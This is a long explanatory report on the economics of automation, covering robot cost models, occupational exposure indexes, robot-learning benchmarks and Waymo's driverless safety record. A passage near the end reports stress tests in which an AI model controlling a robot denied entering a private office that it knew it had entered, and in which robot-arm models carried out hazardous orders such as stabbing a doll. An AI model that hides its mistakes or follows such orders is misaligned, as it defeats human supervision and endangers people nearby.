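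Welders do more varied work. A robot with cameras and AI can weld, but somebody also has to line up heavy parts, climb a ladder to reach an awkward joint and inspect the finished seam. Automating all of this would cost about five times as much as the welder, because the extra machines are expensive and each would stand idle for much of the day.

But a firm can automate only part of a job. Suppose a welder costs $60,000 a year and spends 40 percent of the time welding, and a welding robot costs $50,000 a year. In a workshop with one welder, the robot saves $24,000 of the welder's time and loses money. In a shipyard with five welders, welding takes up $120,000 of their time. Even if the robot can do the welding of only three, it saves $72,000 of that time, which is more than it costs. The yard then needs fewer welders, and those who stay spend more of their time positioning and inspecting.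 The yard saves the money only if it can bring the parts to the robot without paying someone to stand beside it.

So the same robot can be too expensive for the occupation as a whole but worth buying for a large employer. A single cost ratio for welding probably understates the threat robots pose to welders in large yards and overstates it for those in small workshops.

### If one general robot replaces custom engineering

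The 40-year projection extends a past trend in robot prices, but Legate-Yang and Massenkoff's list of costs includes much more than the price of the robot. For the total to fall 70 percent, installation and supervision must get cheaper too, and much of their cost is the time of skilled people. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, cite earlier findings that the cost and time of fitting a robot into a workplace were major barriers relative to the cost of the hardware. They add that physical AI, meaning robots that apply what they have learned to new tasks and places, promises to lower this cost and the skill needed to program and maintain the robots.

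A hypothetical packing station shows why that would matter. A worker costs $45,000 a year. The robot costs $60,000, engineers charge $180,000 to design and install the station, and both robot and station last six years. In the third row, a general robot that the firm can train with a few demonstrations cuts the engineering cost to $30,000.

| Version | Robot | Engineering | Upkeep and power | Supervision | Total a year |
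|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom station | $10,000 | $30,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| Custom station, robot 70% cheaper | $3,000 | $30,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 | $53,000 |
| General robot | $10,000 | $5,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 | $35,000 |
| General robot, twice the supervision | $10,000 | $5,000 | $8,000 | $24,000 | $47,000 |
| General robot at two-thirds of the speed | $15,000 | $7,500 | $12,000 | $18,000 | $52,500 |

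Cutting the robot's price by 70 percent, which would take forty years at the past rate of decline, lowers the total yearly cost by only 12 percent, and the worker keeps the job. Removing most of the engineering lowers that cost by 42 percent at once, even if the robot's price stays the same. So if general robots work as their makers hope, past price trends are a poor guide to when they will cost less than human workers.

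The last two rows give reasons to doubt that this will happen soon. A general robot once again costs more than the worker if it gets stuck often enough to need twice the supervision, or if it is a third slower. The projection therefore depends more on speed and reliability than on the price of motors, and nobody can infer either from a price trend.

General robots also compete with custom machines built to one design for many sites. If a firm builds several identical stations and pays for the design once, the custom version in the first row costs $30,000 plus $30,000 divided by the number of stations, which makes it cheaper than the general robot beyond six stations. According to Palihapitiya, Travis Kalanick, who runs the industrial AI company Atoms, similarly thinks humanoid robots suit small-scale tasks in places built for people, while industrial work needs specialised machines. Elon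 Musk is betting on volume instead. He told investors in October 2026 that Tesla had begun early production on a line designed for a million humanoids a year. At full speed, that line would match global 2025 sales of full-size humanoids in under three days. Output on that scale would make past prices even less informative, but the line has not yet reached it.

The general robot would therefore make the most difference where work is varied and each site is small, as in hotels, shops and small warehouses. Firms there also can't justify rebuilding the room for a robot. So a robot that needs no special surroundings would raise two of Anthropic's numbers, the share of work that is cheap enough to automate and the share that robots can do outside fenced spaces.

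Even present costs are in dispute. The title of Minevich (2026), *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, gives the range. Against a worker who costs $20 an hour, a $2 robot breaks even at a tenth of the worker's speed, while a $35 robot has to work 1.75 times as fast. At $2 an hour, robots would already be competitive for far more than 0.3 percent of work, unless they are extremely slow or the figure leaves out installation and supervision.

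Anthropic lists robots' limited abilities, regulation and people's preferences as barriers besides cost. A client who wants a person to help with a bath may refuse a cheaper robot.

### Fifty years of robot-exposed jobs

Legate-Yang and Massenkoff also looked back over fifty years and found that pay and employment fell further in jobs more exposed to robots. Each year, robots became able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they previously couldn't.

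If that 2 percent rate was constant and the mix of physical work was the same as now, robots could do about 29 percent of it fifty years ago, compared with 74 percent today. In another forty years they could do about 88 percent, or 41 percent of all work, but the price trend would make them cheaper than people for only 10 percent of all work. On past trends, then, cost would limit the use of robots more than their abilities would for decades. The 2 percent rate may not last, because it comes from a period when engineers programmed most robots by hand.

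The correlation with pay and employment is harder to interpret. A fall in both suggests that employers wanted less of the work, because in Autor and Thompson's expertise model a change in the work's difficulty normally moves pay and employment in opposite directions. But robots are only one possible reason for weaker demand. Many exposed jobs are in manufacturing, where imports also replaced American workers. Men without degrees hold a large share of the exposed jobs, and their pay and employment fell for other reasons too.

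Another problem is that the exposure score describes what robots can do today. Truck drivers score high because driverless vehicles now exist, so any fall in their pay in the 1980s must have had a different cause. The finding shows that work robots can now do was already declining, perhaps because older machines could do parts of it, but not how much of the decline robots caused. To measure that, researchers need to compare similar places or firms that did and did not install robots, and several have tried this with installation records.

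### A ranking built from abilities

Sartor, Seamans and Thompson ask which jobs depend on abilities that robot makers are trying to build, rather than which jobs today's robots can do. They adapted the method Felten, Raj and Seamans used for AI, starting by using a language model to extract 16 robot capabilities from 78 academic, industry and standards documents. The capabilities include grasping, moving over ground, planning a path, sensing touch and helping a person physically. They then had another model rate how closely each capability relates to each of the 52 abilities in O*NET, from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (strongly related). The model rated each of the 832 pairs twenty times, taking the roles of a robotics engineer, an occupational therapist, an industrial engineer and a safety inspector.

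The average rating divided by 4 is X_ca, the relatedness of capability c to ability a. Adding up the 16 capabilities gives a total for each ability:

R_a = X_1a + X_2a + … + X_16a.

Spatial orientation, the ability to know where one is in relation to other things, has the highest total, at 11.75. Manual dexterity has 7.00, oral expression 1.54 and written expression 0.31. An occupation's exposure is the average of these totals, weighted by how much it uses each ability:

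exposure of occupation o = Σ R_a × w_oa / Σ w_oa, where w_oa = (importance / 5) × (level / 7).

O*NET rates the importance of each ability to a job from 1 to 5 and the level the job requires from 0 to 7. For example, a hypothetical packer who needs only manual dexterity, with a weight of 0.40, and oral expression, with a weight of 0.12, has an exposure of (7.00 × 0.40 + 1.54 × 0.12) / 0.52, or 5.7. A support agent with the two weights swapped has an exposure of 2.8. Sartor and colleagues then rescale the scores across occupations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

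Across 774 occupations, the scores range from −2.38 to 2.11. Pile-driver operators rank first, followed by sewing machine operators and hand sewers. Forklift and heavy truck drivers are also in the top ten. University teachers of foreign languages rank last, just below telemarketers and university teachers of political science.

Average exposure to robots falls as pay rises, from 0.23 in the lowest-paid group of occupations to −0.65 in the highest-paid. It also falls with education, from 0.85 where jobs require the least to −1.22 where they require the most. Language models show the reverse pattern for both. Occupations with few women score much higher for robots than those with many. Across 22 job families, the robot ranking is nearly the reverse of Felten's ranking for language models, with a correlation of −0.93. Construction ranks highest for robots and lowest for language models.

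Robots and AI also affect different places. 18 percent of workers are in industries with high robot exposure, compared with 43 percent for AI. The share with high robot exposure is 24 percent in Kentucky and 12 percent in New York State. In New York City, 58 percent of workers are in industries with high AI exposure.

Sartor and colleagues call their scores an upper bound because the scores measure relatedness, not whether a robot can do the work now, what it would cost, or whether it would be legal and safe. They told the rating model to assume that the robot already has the capability. Airline pilots rank 14th because flying draws on spatial orientation and control of a machine, but the ranking doesn't account for whether passengers or regulators would accept a plane without pilots.

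The ranking is stable, but most of the score depends on whether the job is physical, as Rai also found for AI indexes. A second language model ranked occupations in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.98), and removing any one capability hardly changes the ranking. Sartor and colleagues also built a crude version that gives every physical or movement ability a score of 1 and every other ability 0, and its ranking correlates with the full version's at 0.93. The 16 capabilities matter mainly for exceptions such as pilots and air traffic controllers, who rank higher than in the crude version, and dancers, who rank lower.

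In a small check, seven people rated 50 of the pairs. Their ranking broadly matched the model's, with a correlation of 0.76, but they rated 82 percent of the pairs higher than the model did. The scores therefore show which occupations are more exposed than others, but not what percentage of the work robots could do.

### Where the rankings differ

Webb's older index, which scores tasks by their overlap with robot patents, largely reflects programmed machines for repetitive factory work, but it ranks occupations in a similar order to the two new indexes. Across the 332 occupations that all three cover, Sartor and colleagues' ranking correlates at 0.79 with Webb's and 0.77 with Anthropic's, and Webb's correlates at 0.70 with Anthropic's. Much of this agreement probably comes from the difference between physical and desk work, so the occupations that the indexes rank differently are more interesting.

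| Work | Sartor and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driving | In the top ten | Highly exposed |
| Warehouse work | Forklift drivers in the top ten | Highly exposed |
| Repair | Well above average (0.92) for the whole family of repair and installation jobs | Low for general repair |
| Dentistry | High | Near zero |
| Nursing | Near average (0.06) for the family that includes nurses | Low |
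| Bank tellers | Lower | Higher |

Driving and warehouse work score high in both new indexes, for partly different reasons. The work depends on abilities that roboticists have targeted for decades, such as finding a route and gripping an object, and machines already do some of it. These forecasts are the strongest in either index because they do not depend on a future breakthrough in capability. Sartor and colleagues' index understates the risk of automation for tellers, because a machine can count and dispense money without any of the abilities they associate with robots.

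The dentist and the repairer rank high on abilities because both use steady hands and close vision all day. Neither ranks high on today's robots, because no robot has been shown to do most of the work. A repairer also has to find a different fault in each building, often behind a panel or under a sink, and controlling the surroundings doesn't help much because the broken thing is part of them. The two indexes therefore differ most clearly on repair. Anthropic's rating is somewhat reassuring for a young plumber looking ahead ten years, but the abilities ranking may be the more relevant warning over a forty-year career.

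Care work scores low for today's robots because it combines fine handwork with a person who moves, reacts and can be hurt. Sartor and colleagues' index puts the job family that includes home care aides at exactly the average, but it counts physical assistance as a capability robots have mastered, and present systems are far from that. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which five of Anthropic's latest models controlled a robot in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they only had to describe what they would do. When they controlled the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The situations were designed to provoke failures, so these rates would not hold in ordinary use. But a rating of whether a robot can lift a cup or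 hand over an object would miss this kind of error, which an aide's employer could not tolerate.

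## Tests of learning robots on physical tasks

Sartor and colleagues scored occupations on the assumption that a robot already has each capability, such as grasping an object or crossing a room. Tests on actual tasks measure how often a robot succeeds, how long it takes, and whether it still succeeds with objects and in places it wasn't trained on, which roboticists call transfer. An employer needs all three to work out a robot's cost per unit.

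### How developers train a robot

A programmed arm in a car factory repeats a path set by an engineer. It can weld the same joint on thousands of frames, but if a frame sits five centimetres to the left, the arm welds in the wrong place. A robot foundation model instead computes each movement from what its cameras show at that moment, so it can adjust to a frame that has moved or fold a towel that has landed in a heap.

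Developers first pretrain the model on broad data, which gives it a general grasp of objects and how they move. According to Rivière and Denain's *Where Autonomy Works* (2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, some companies begin with a model that already handles text and pictures, some with one that generates video, and others with simulated robots or recordings of real ones.

Next, an operator demonstrates a task by steering the robot with a remote control while a computer records the camera images and the movements. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how Google researchers used this method in 2023 to build RT-2. They started with a language model that could already interpret pictures and trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations until it could turn an instruction and a camera image into numbers for the gripper's position and rotation.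 Roboticists call this a vision-language-action model.

Developers adapt the model to a task by training it on recordings of operators demonstrating that task, often hundreds of times. Practice by trial and error can then improve it. After such practice, a ByteDance robot threads shoelaces through eyelets successfully 83 percent of the time, taking about five times as long as a person.

The robot works in a loop. The model takes an instruction such as "put the towel in the basket", the current camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, and returns the next short series of movements. The motors carry them out, the cameras take new pictures, and the loop repeats. Larger models take longer to complete each round. The largest version of RT-2 ran on four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second.

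Broad pretraining seems to be worth the trouble. Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison between a pretrained model, adapted to each task, and models trained on a single task. In 1,800 real runs and 47,000 simulated ones, the pretrained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly every task. Every leading company working on household chores or complex assembly now starts from a pretrained model. The robots already earning money in warehouses and on delivery routes mostly do simpler work, for which purpose-built systems are good enough.

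### Six tasks in February 2026

Rivière and Denain sort tasks into five levels of readiness. At the "early research" level, robots have shown only fragments of the task. At "significant limits in lab", they have shown individual skills under severe constraints, and at "validated in lab", they can perform most of the skills with reasonable reliability in a controlled place. "Pilot deployment" means real use in a few locations, and "production deployment" requires proven economic value at commercial standards of safety and quality.

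| Task | Level | Success | Speed | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and stowing mixed warehouse items | Production deployment | Over 99% | Close to a person's | Thousands of kinds of item, in an area without people |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor | Validated in lab | About 95% over one hour | Four times slower | Not shown |
| Connecting cables inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab | No attempt at the full task; 100% for four rigid plugs within easy reach | 27 seconds a plug | Not shown for a cramped case |
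| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Early research | No figure; a robot positions planks and a person drives the screws | No figure | Not shown |
| Folding laundry | Validated in lab | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans | Towels about five times slower, jeans at least ten | 50 new items in a new home |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot does the whole job | Loading dishes about 40% slower | Some cleaning in new homes; unfamiliar dishes and dried food untested |

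Robots score best at packing and stowing because the firm controls the surroundings, which is also the reason Autor gave for the success of factory robots. Results also differ between jobs that share a name, such as folding laundry. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4 percent, at about 60 percent of a person's speed, and the company's machines have folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients. Hotels wash many identical towels, so folding them is much closer to automation than folding a family's mixed laundry.

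The robots in the review are typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain consider this a smaller obstacle than weak transfer, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But compared with a person's eight-hour shift, those hours only make up for a robot being 2.5 times slower. The parcel robot, which is four times slower, would do only five hours' worth of a person's work in a day, so the firm would save money only if the robot cost less per day than five-eighths of the worker's daily wage.

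Precision was the other weak point. The "Robot Olympics" is a roboticist's list of chores that he expected to be too hard for current methods, including unlocking a door with a key and spreading peanut butter. The start-up Physical Intelligence taught its robots these skills within months, using under nine hours of new data for most tasks. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist said he had thought the key and the peanut butter would require a sense of touch, but the robots managed with cameras alone. Their average success rate was about 52 percent, and they took five times as long as a person to unlock the door.

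### What a video leaves out

A video of a robot unlocking a door shows that the hardware and model can do it once. It doesn't show how often they succeed, because the company may have filmed forty attempts and published the best. Videos can also mislead about speed, since some of robots tidying bedrooms run at up to ten times the real pace. A person may even be controlling the robot remotely, as seems to be the case in a video of the humanoid Neo watering plants. The parcel-sorting result in the table is more informative than most because the manufacturer, Figure, showed a full hour without cuts.

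Familiar objects can also make a robot look more capable than it is. In Physical Intelligence's video, the robot orients the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on that lock. The furniture robot lifts a plank by handles that researchers had added for it. Either robot might fail in a home with different objects.

People also reset the scene between attempts, so each try begins from a good position, whereas a hotel has no one to restore the room after a robot knocks over a lamp. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), several language models wrote programs that kept a simulated robot dog on its feet, but few balanced it well on the first attempt, and the researchers put the dog back upright after each fall. In some runs that began with the dog on its back, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 never got it to stand.

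Even an honest test often has too few runs to show how reliable a robot is. A robot that succeeds 86 percent of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through twenty runs without a failure. To show with 95 percent confidence that a robot succeeds more than 99 percent of the time, testers need 300 runs in a row without a failure, and for 99.9 percent they need about 3,000. Someone has to set up every run on a real robot, so researchers rely on simulators and shared leaderboards. These have problems too. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered to compare rival robot models for a public ranking and then often left their assigned comparisons unfinished.

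### Ten steps at 95 percent

Suppose a robot clears a breakfast table in ten steps and succeeds at each 95 percent of the time. If the steps are independent and one failure spoils the job, it clears the whole table with a probability of

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

This is the O-ring problem again, with success rates in place of quality. The table repeats the calculation for other success rates and for a job of thirty steps, which is a conservative guess for cleaning a hotel room.

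| Success per step | Ten steps | Thirty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

If a robot notices its mistakes and can retry each failed step once, success per step rises from 95 to 99.75 percent, and the ten-step job succeeds 97.5 percent of the time. If half of the failures can't be retried, because the robot has broken a plate or spilled the milk, the job succeeds only 77 percent of the time. Recovery therefore matters about as much as first-try accuracy, and a test that stops at the first error doesn't measure it.

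A robot's failure rate also determines how much a firm spends on supervision. At a hypothetical station that handles 200 parcels an hour, a 95 percent success rate means ten failures an hour, so a person has to stay close by. At 99.9 percent, there is one failure every five hours, and one person can look after many stations. Whether the robot replaces a worker or a worker still has to watch it therefore depends on the last few percentage points of reliability.

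### Language models that move the arm

In February, Rivière and Denain expected general language models to decide what a robot should do, such as where a dish belongs, while specialised models controlled its movements. Roboticists had divided the work this way since at least 2022. Evidence from July still supported that expectation. Berman and colleagues had general models control a simulated arm in kitchen-like tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, and the models completed between 0 and 5.5 percent of the tasks when they chose the movements themselves.

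OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Within weeks, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested it on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks for a two-armed robot. They gave Astra no robot training. At each turn it received three camera images and the position of both arms, and replied with the next point a gripper should move to. Ordinary software turned that point into joint angles, and Astra then saw how far the gripper was from its target. It had up to 100 turns per attempt.

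Astra succeeded in 22.5 percent of 2,100 attempts, more than any of the 40 purpose-built robot models on the public leaderboard. The best of those, DM0.5, reached 19.3 percent. RoboDojo groups its tasks into five kinds, and Astra's lead comes from two of them.

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation to changed conditions | 30.5% | 11.0% |
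| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

Astra did best on tasks where the hard part was understanding what to do. It arranged blocks to form the largest possible number in 60 percent of attempts, while no robot model succeeded more than 5 percent of the time. In a task based on the tile game mahjong, it identified the right tile but never completed the move, while the best robot model completed it 90 percent of the time. Astra also never inserted tubes into a rack successfully, and when building a tower, it knocked over the standing blocks as it reached for the next one.

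The comparison somewhat favors Astra, because Zhang and colleagues gave it a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the robot models did not have. Language models in general did not do well. GPT-5.5, tested in the same way, succeeded 0.9 percent of the time. Astra's lead was not limited to one benchmark, however. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a second study, *Astranomy* by Yang, Khetan and Zhang of the chip maker NVIDIA, as further evidence that Astra beat the best purpose-built models at handling objects.

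Tests on physical arms show the same gap between understanding a task and physically doing it. In Huxiu's Chinese report *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Zhang and colleagues abandoned their real-robot tests after Astra repeatedly ordered unsafe movements and damaged equipment. *VICTR* (2026), which compared Astra with a robot model on a two-armed machine, also concluded that Astra plans well but is limited by its execution.

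Developers can combine a language model with a trained robot model. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robot company Galbot had Astra correct targets and line up the gripper while a trained robot model did the rest. Together they succeeded in 48 percent of attempts on part of RoboDojo. In July, Berman and colleagues had found that a supervising language model usually made a good robot model perform slightly worse, though the strongest language models helped with tasks that the robot model could not do alone.

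Whether Astra learns from demonstrations depends on how many it sees. When Zhang and colleagues showed it one demonstration from a different layout of the same task, its success rate fell from 22.9 to 17.9 percent, perhaps because it copied positions that no longer applied. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a simulated humanoid controlled by Astra improved from 65 successes in 80 attempts to 77 with about 100 demonstrations per task. A warehouse might therefore be able to teach a robot to handle a new product with an afternoon of recordings and no retraining, at least if the movements don't need great precision.

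Newer models had changed the results again by November. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave nine models control of a simulated humanoid for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts at a task, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models got a total of five dishes into the rack, and none put any laundry into a washing machine.

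Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, tracks five benchmarks in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). The share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80 percent of the time took a year to rise from 17 to 25 percent, then reached 43 percent in the three months to November. Performance on precision tasks improved sharply in those three months, after a year in which the company had measured no progress. General language models now rank first and second in Playground's index, ahead of every model built for robots.

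Specialised robot models still beat general ones at some kinds of handling. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest in which Opus 5.5, Astra and two other general models were well ahead at following instructions and judging space, but all four lost to a robot model at opening doors, pouring and stocking. One general model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly until the instruction specified the handles, which a new kitchen porter would know to use.

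### Which of the February findings still hold

Rivière and Denain's judgment of transfer is now their most outdated. In February they called transfer the main bottleneck, because nearly every demonstration showed a robot adapted to one task in one setting. GPT-6 Astra led the RoboDojo leaderboard without such adaptation, and GPT-6.2 Astra did most of its tasks in rooms it had never seen. For semi-routine work, transfer matters more than the average score, because the variety of cases in hotels and small warehouses made custom engineering so expensive.

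Their view of speed now seems too relaxed for robots that run on general models. Williams reports that Astra pauses for seconds between movements. In the contest that Wallstreetcn describes, one set of runs averaged 32.5 minutes each, and 58 minutes when the researchers withheld feedback on how far each movement had missed. Berman and colleagues estimate that keeping a legged robot balanced requires about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested could give fewer than one. Working twenty hours a day can't make up for a gap that large. One likely solution is for the large model to plan while a small, fast model on the robot controls its movements. Zeyu Shen, a Princeton researcher whom Williams interviewed, adds that a robot would need the small model anyway in case the internet connection drops.

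The strongest systems are also the most expensive to run. Playground projects that, if the recent pace holds, the best system will within a year succeed at 90 percent of the hardest tasks in a prominent test on real robots, taking minutes and costing about $12 per task. At $20 an hour, $12 buys 36 minutes of a person's time, so even that robot would be an expensive way to load one dishwasher. But the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling quickly, so cost may stop being an obstacle sooner than reliability does.

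The new tests don't move any of the six tasks in the table to a higher level. The dishwasher results suggest that kitchen cleaning remains beyond general models, and a success rate of 61 percent in simulation is far below the 99 percent that warehouses expect. Laundry folding, parcel sorting and furniture assembly need new trials before anyone can say how much has changed since February.

### Reliability around people

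Most of these tests record only whether a robot completed the task, but near people, how it fails matters as much as how often. One of the models that Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested brought a toddler a knife. The models often misread their surroundings, so better vision and spatial judgment should prevent some of these errors.

In 62 of 100 runs, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had, which is harder to attribute to poor vision. A hotel or care agency can't have a supervisor in every room, so it would depend on the robot's own account of what went wrong. Even if such denials are rare outside these stress tests, a robot that hides its mistakes undermines the supervision meant to make up for its imperfect reliability.

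Robots can also follow harmful instructions. Downing (2026), in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, reports experiments in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic controlled real robot arms and were told to do hazardous things, such as stabbing a baby doll and mixing bleach with other chemicals. The models did not have to be tricked into going along. This kind of harm is more likely in a home, where a robot takes orders from whoever is in the room, including children and confused patients, than in a packing job where the robot works behind a fence.

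None of these tests had a robot lift a person, which is the part of care work where errors do the most harm. A robot that moved a client between bed and chair four times a day and dropped the client once in 1,000 lifts would be 99.9 percent reliable, better than almost anything in Epoch's review, but it would have an accident about every eight months. To show that a robot was safer than that, its maker would need about 3,000 lifts in a row without a fall. Simulated lifts would not be enough, because it is hard to simulate a frail person who grabs at the robot's arm or faints halfway.

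## Driverless vehicles and robots in commercial use

Commercial use exposes rare failures that tests miss. Showing that a robot succeeds more than 99.9 percent of the time takes 3,000 trials without a failure, which few laboratories can run. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gives about that many rides every hour, so a fault that occurs once in a million rides turns up about every two weeks. Commercial use also shows how many people a firm needs to support its machines and what regulators will tolerate.

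### Driving for paying passengers

In 2003 Autor, Levy and Murnane classed truck driving as a task with little scope for computers. In 2009 Google started the self-driving project that became Waymo. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023, and began limited service in Austin in 2024. Its passengers in California could ride on freeways from November 2025. The dates for Waymo's service come from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund.

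Engineers grade automated driving from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). The systems that car buyers can get are mostly Level 2, which steer and brake but need an alert driver, so an employer still has to pay one. Waymo's cars are Level 4, which means they need no human supervision under conditions that the company sets, one city and one type of road at a time. Autor compared Google's 2014 car to a train on invisible tracks. The comparison still partly holds, although Waymo's cars can now drive in much of several large cities.

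Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week. If a human driver completes two rides an hour and works 40 hours a week, that is the work of about 6,250 full-time drivers. The number of drivers displaced is probably lower, because some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or driven themselves.

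### The crash record

Waymo reports that its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. That is 82 percent lower than the rate for human drivers, which is 3.77 per million miles.

Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police crash records and the miles people drive in its cities. It counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It then raises the human rate because the federal road-safety agency estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes never reach the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would fall to about 2.6, but the reduction would still be about 74 percent. The figure of 95 percent fewer serious-injury crashes is less certain because it compares about three such crashes with the 58 implied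 by the human rate.

IIHS independently checked Waymo's safety using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial bumps that a person would never mention to the police, so the researchers read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable driver would have reported. Only 22 percent of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on met that standard, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no driver. The two comparisons agree overall but disagree about individual cities.

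| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Miles without a driver | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes counted | Any reported injury | Serious enough to report to the police |
| All cities | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

The Austin figure from IIHS comes from a small sample, but the gap in San Francisco is harder to dismiss. IIHS counts crashes that only damaged property, while Waymo's injury figure does not. Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for the streets its cars use, which may be more dangerous. IIHS found an 81 percent reduction in injury crashes across all the cities, almost the same as Waymo's figure. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS summary, found that driverless Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less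 often than people did but were rear-ended only 40 percent less often, so much of the remaining risk comes from the people driving behind them.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, so data from its early miles may not reflect how the current version drives. Even so, results from two methods and two organisations broadly agree on injuries. On the city streets where Waymo operates, safety is no longer a good argument for keeping a human driver.

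### Closed lanes, hand signals and school buses

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into a construction closure near Burlingame. Another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

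None of this appears in the crash figures, which leave out freeways and count only crashes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight cases of cars in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Nobody was hurt, but serious crashes are so rare that a regulator who waited for them to appear in the statistics would not act until a car had hit a road worker.

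The failure had happened before. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May after similar incidents. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software could take them into closed construction zones, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026). It gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, and by October its cars were entering closed lanes again. Something similar happened with school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a federal inquiry into whether a software update from late 2025 failed to stop the cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after the update. Each fix seems to have covered the cases engineers had already seen but missed later ones, much as laboratory robots fail with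 objects they haven't seen.

Waymo fixed other faults more quickly. In one collision, a Waymo followed a police officer's directions at a junction, and then something temporarily blocked the officer. Waymo had updated the whole fleet by 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall. Its only remedy for the closed lanes was to keep the cars off freeways.

Both November recalls cover all 4,488 vehicles, because every car runs much the same software. A taxi driver who enters a closed lane may lose a licence while other drivers carry on working, but a fault in Waymo's software can take the whole fleet off the freeway in a day. A haulage or delivery company that replaces its drivers with a single system takes on the same risk, and may need to keep human drivers or a second system as backup. Reimer also expects the public to hold machines to a higher standard than people, and thinks robotaxis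 will have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand.

### The people behind the cars

A Waymo car can send a question about a confusing situation to a remote assistance agent, who advises the car but does not steer it. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February, or one for about every 43 cars in a fleet of 3,000 that gave over 400,000 rides a week.

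Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 290 full-time posts, if each person works 40 of the week's 168 hours. At two rides an hour, the same 400,000 weekly rides would take 5,000 full-time drivers, so remote assistance needs about 6 percent as much labour as driving. This excludes the people who clean, charge, repair and tow the cars, but supervision, which made robots so expensive in the earlier cost estimates, appears to be a small part of the cost of a mature driverless fleet.

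The ratio works only if cars need help at different times. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymos requested confirmation at once. Some stopped and blocked traffic while waiting for an answer. Seventy agents are enough on ordinary days, but a company that wants to be ready for the worst days has to pay for staff who are mostly idle.

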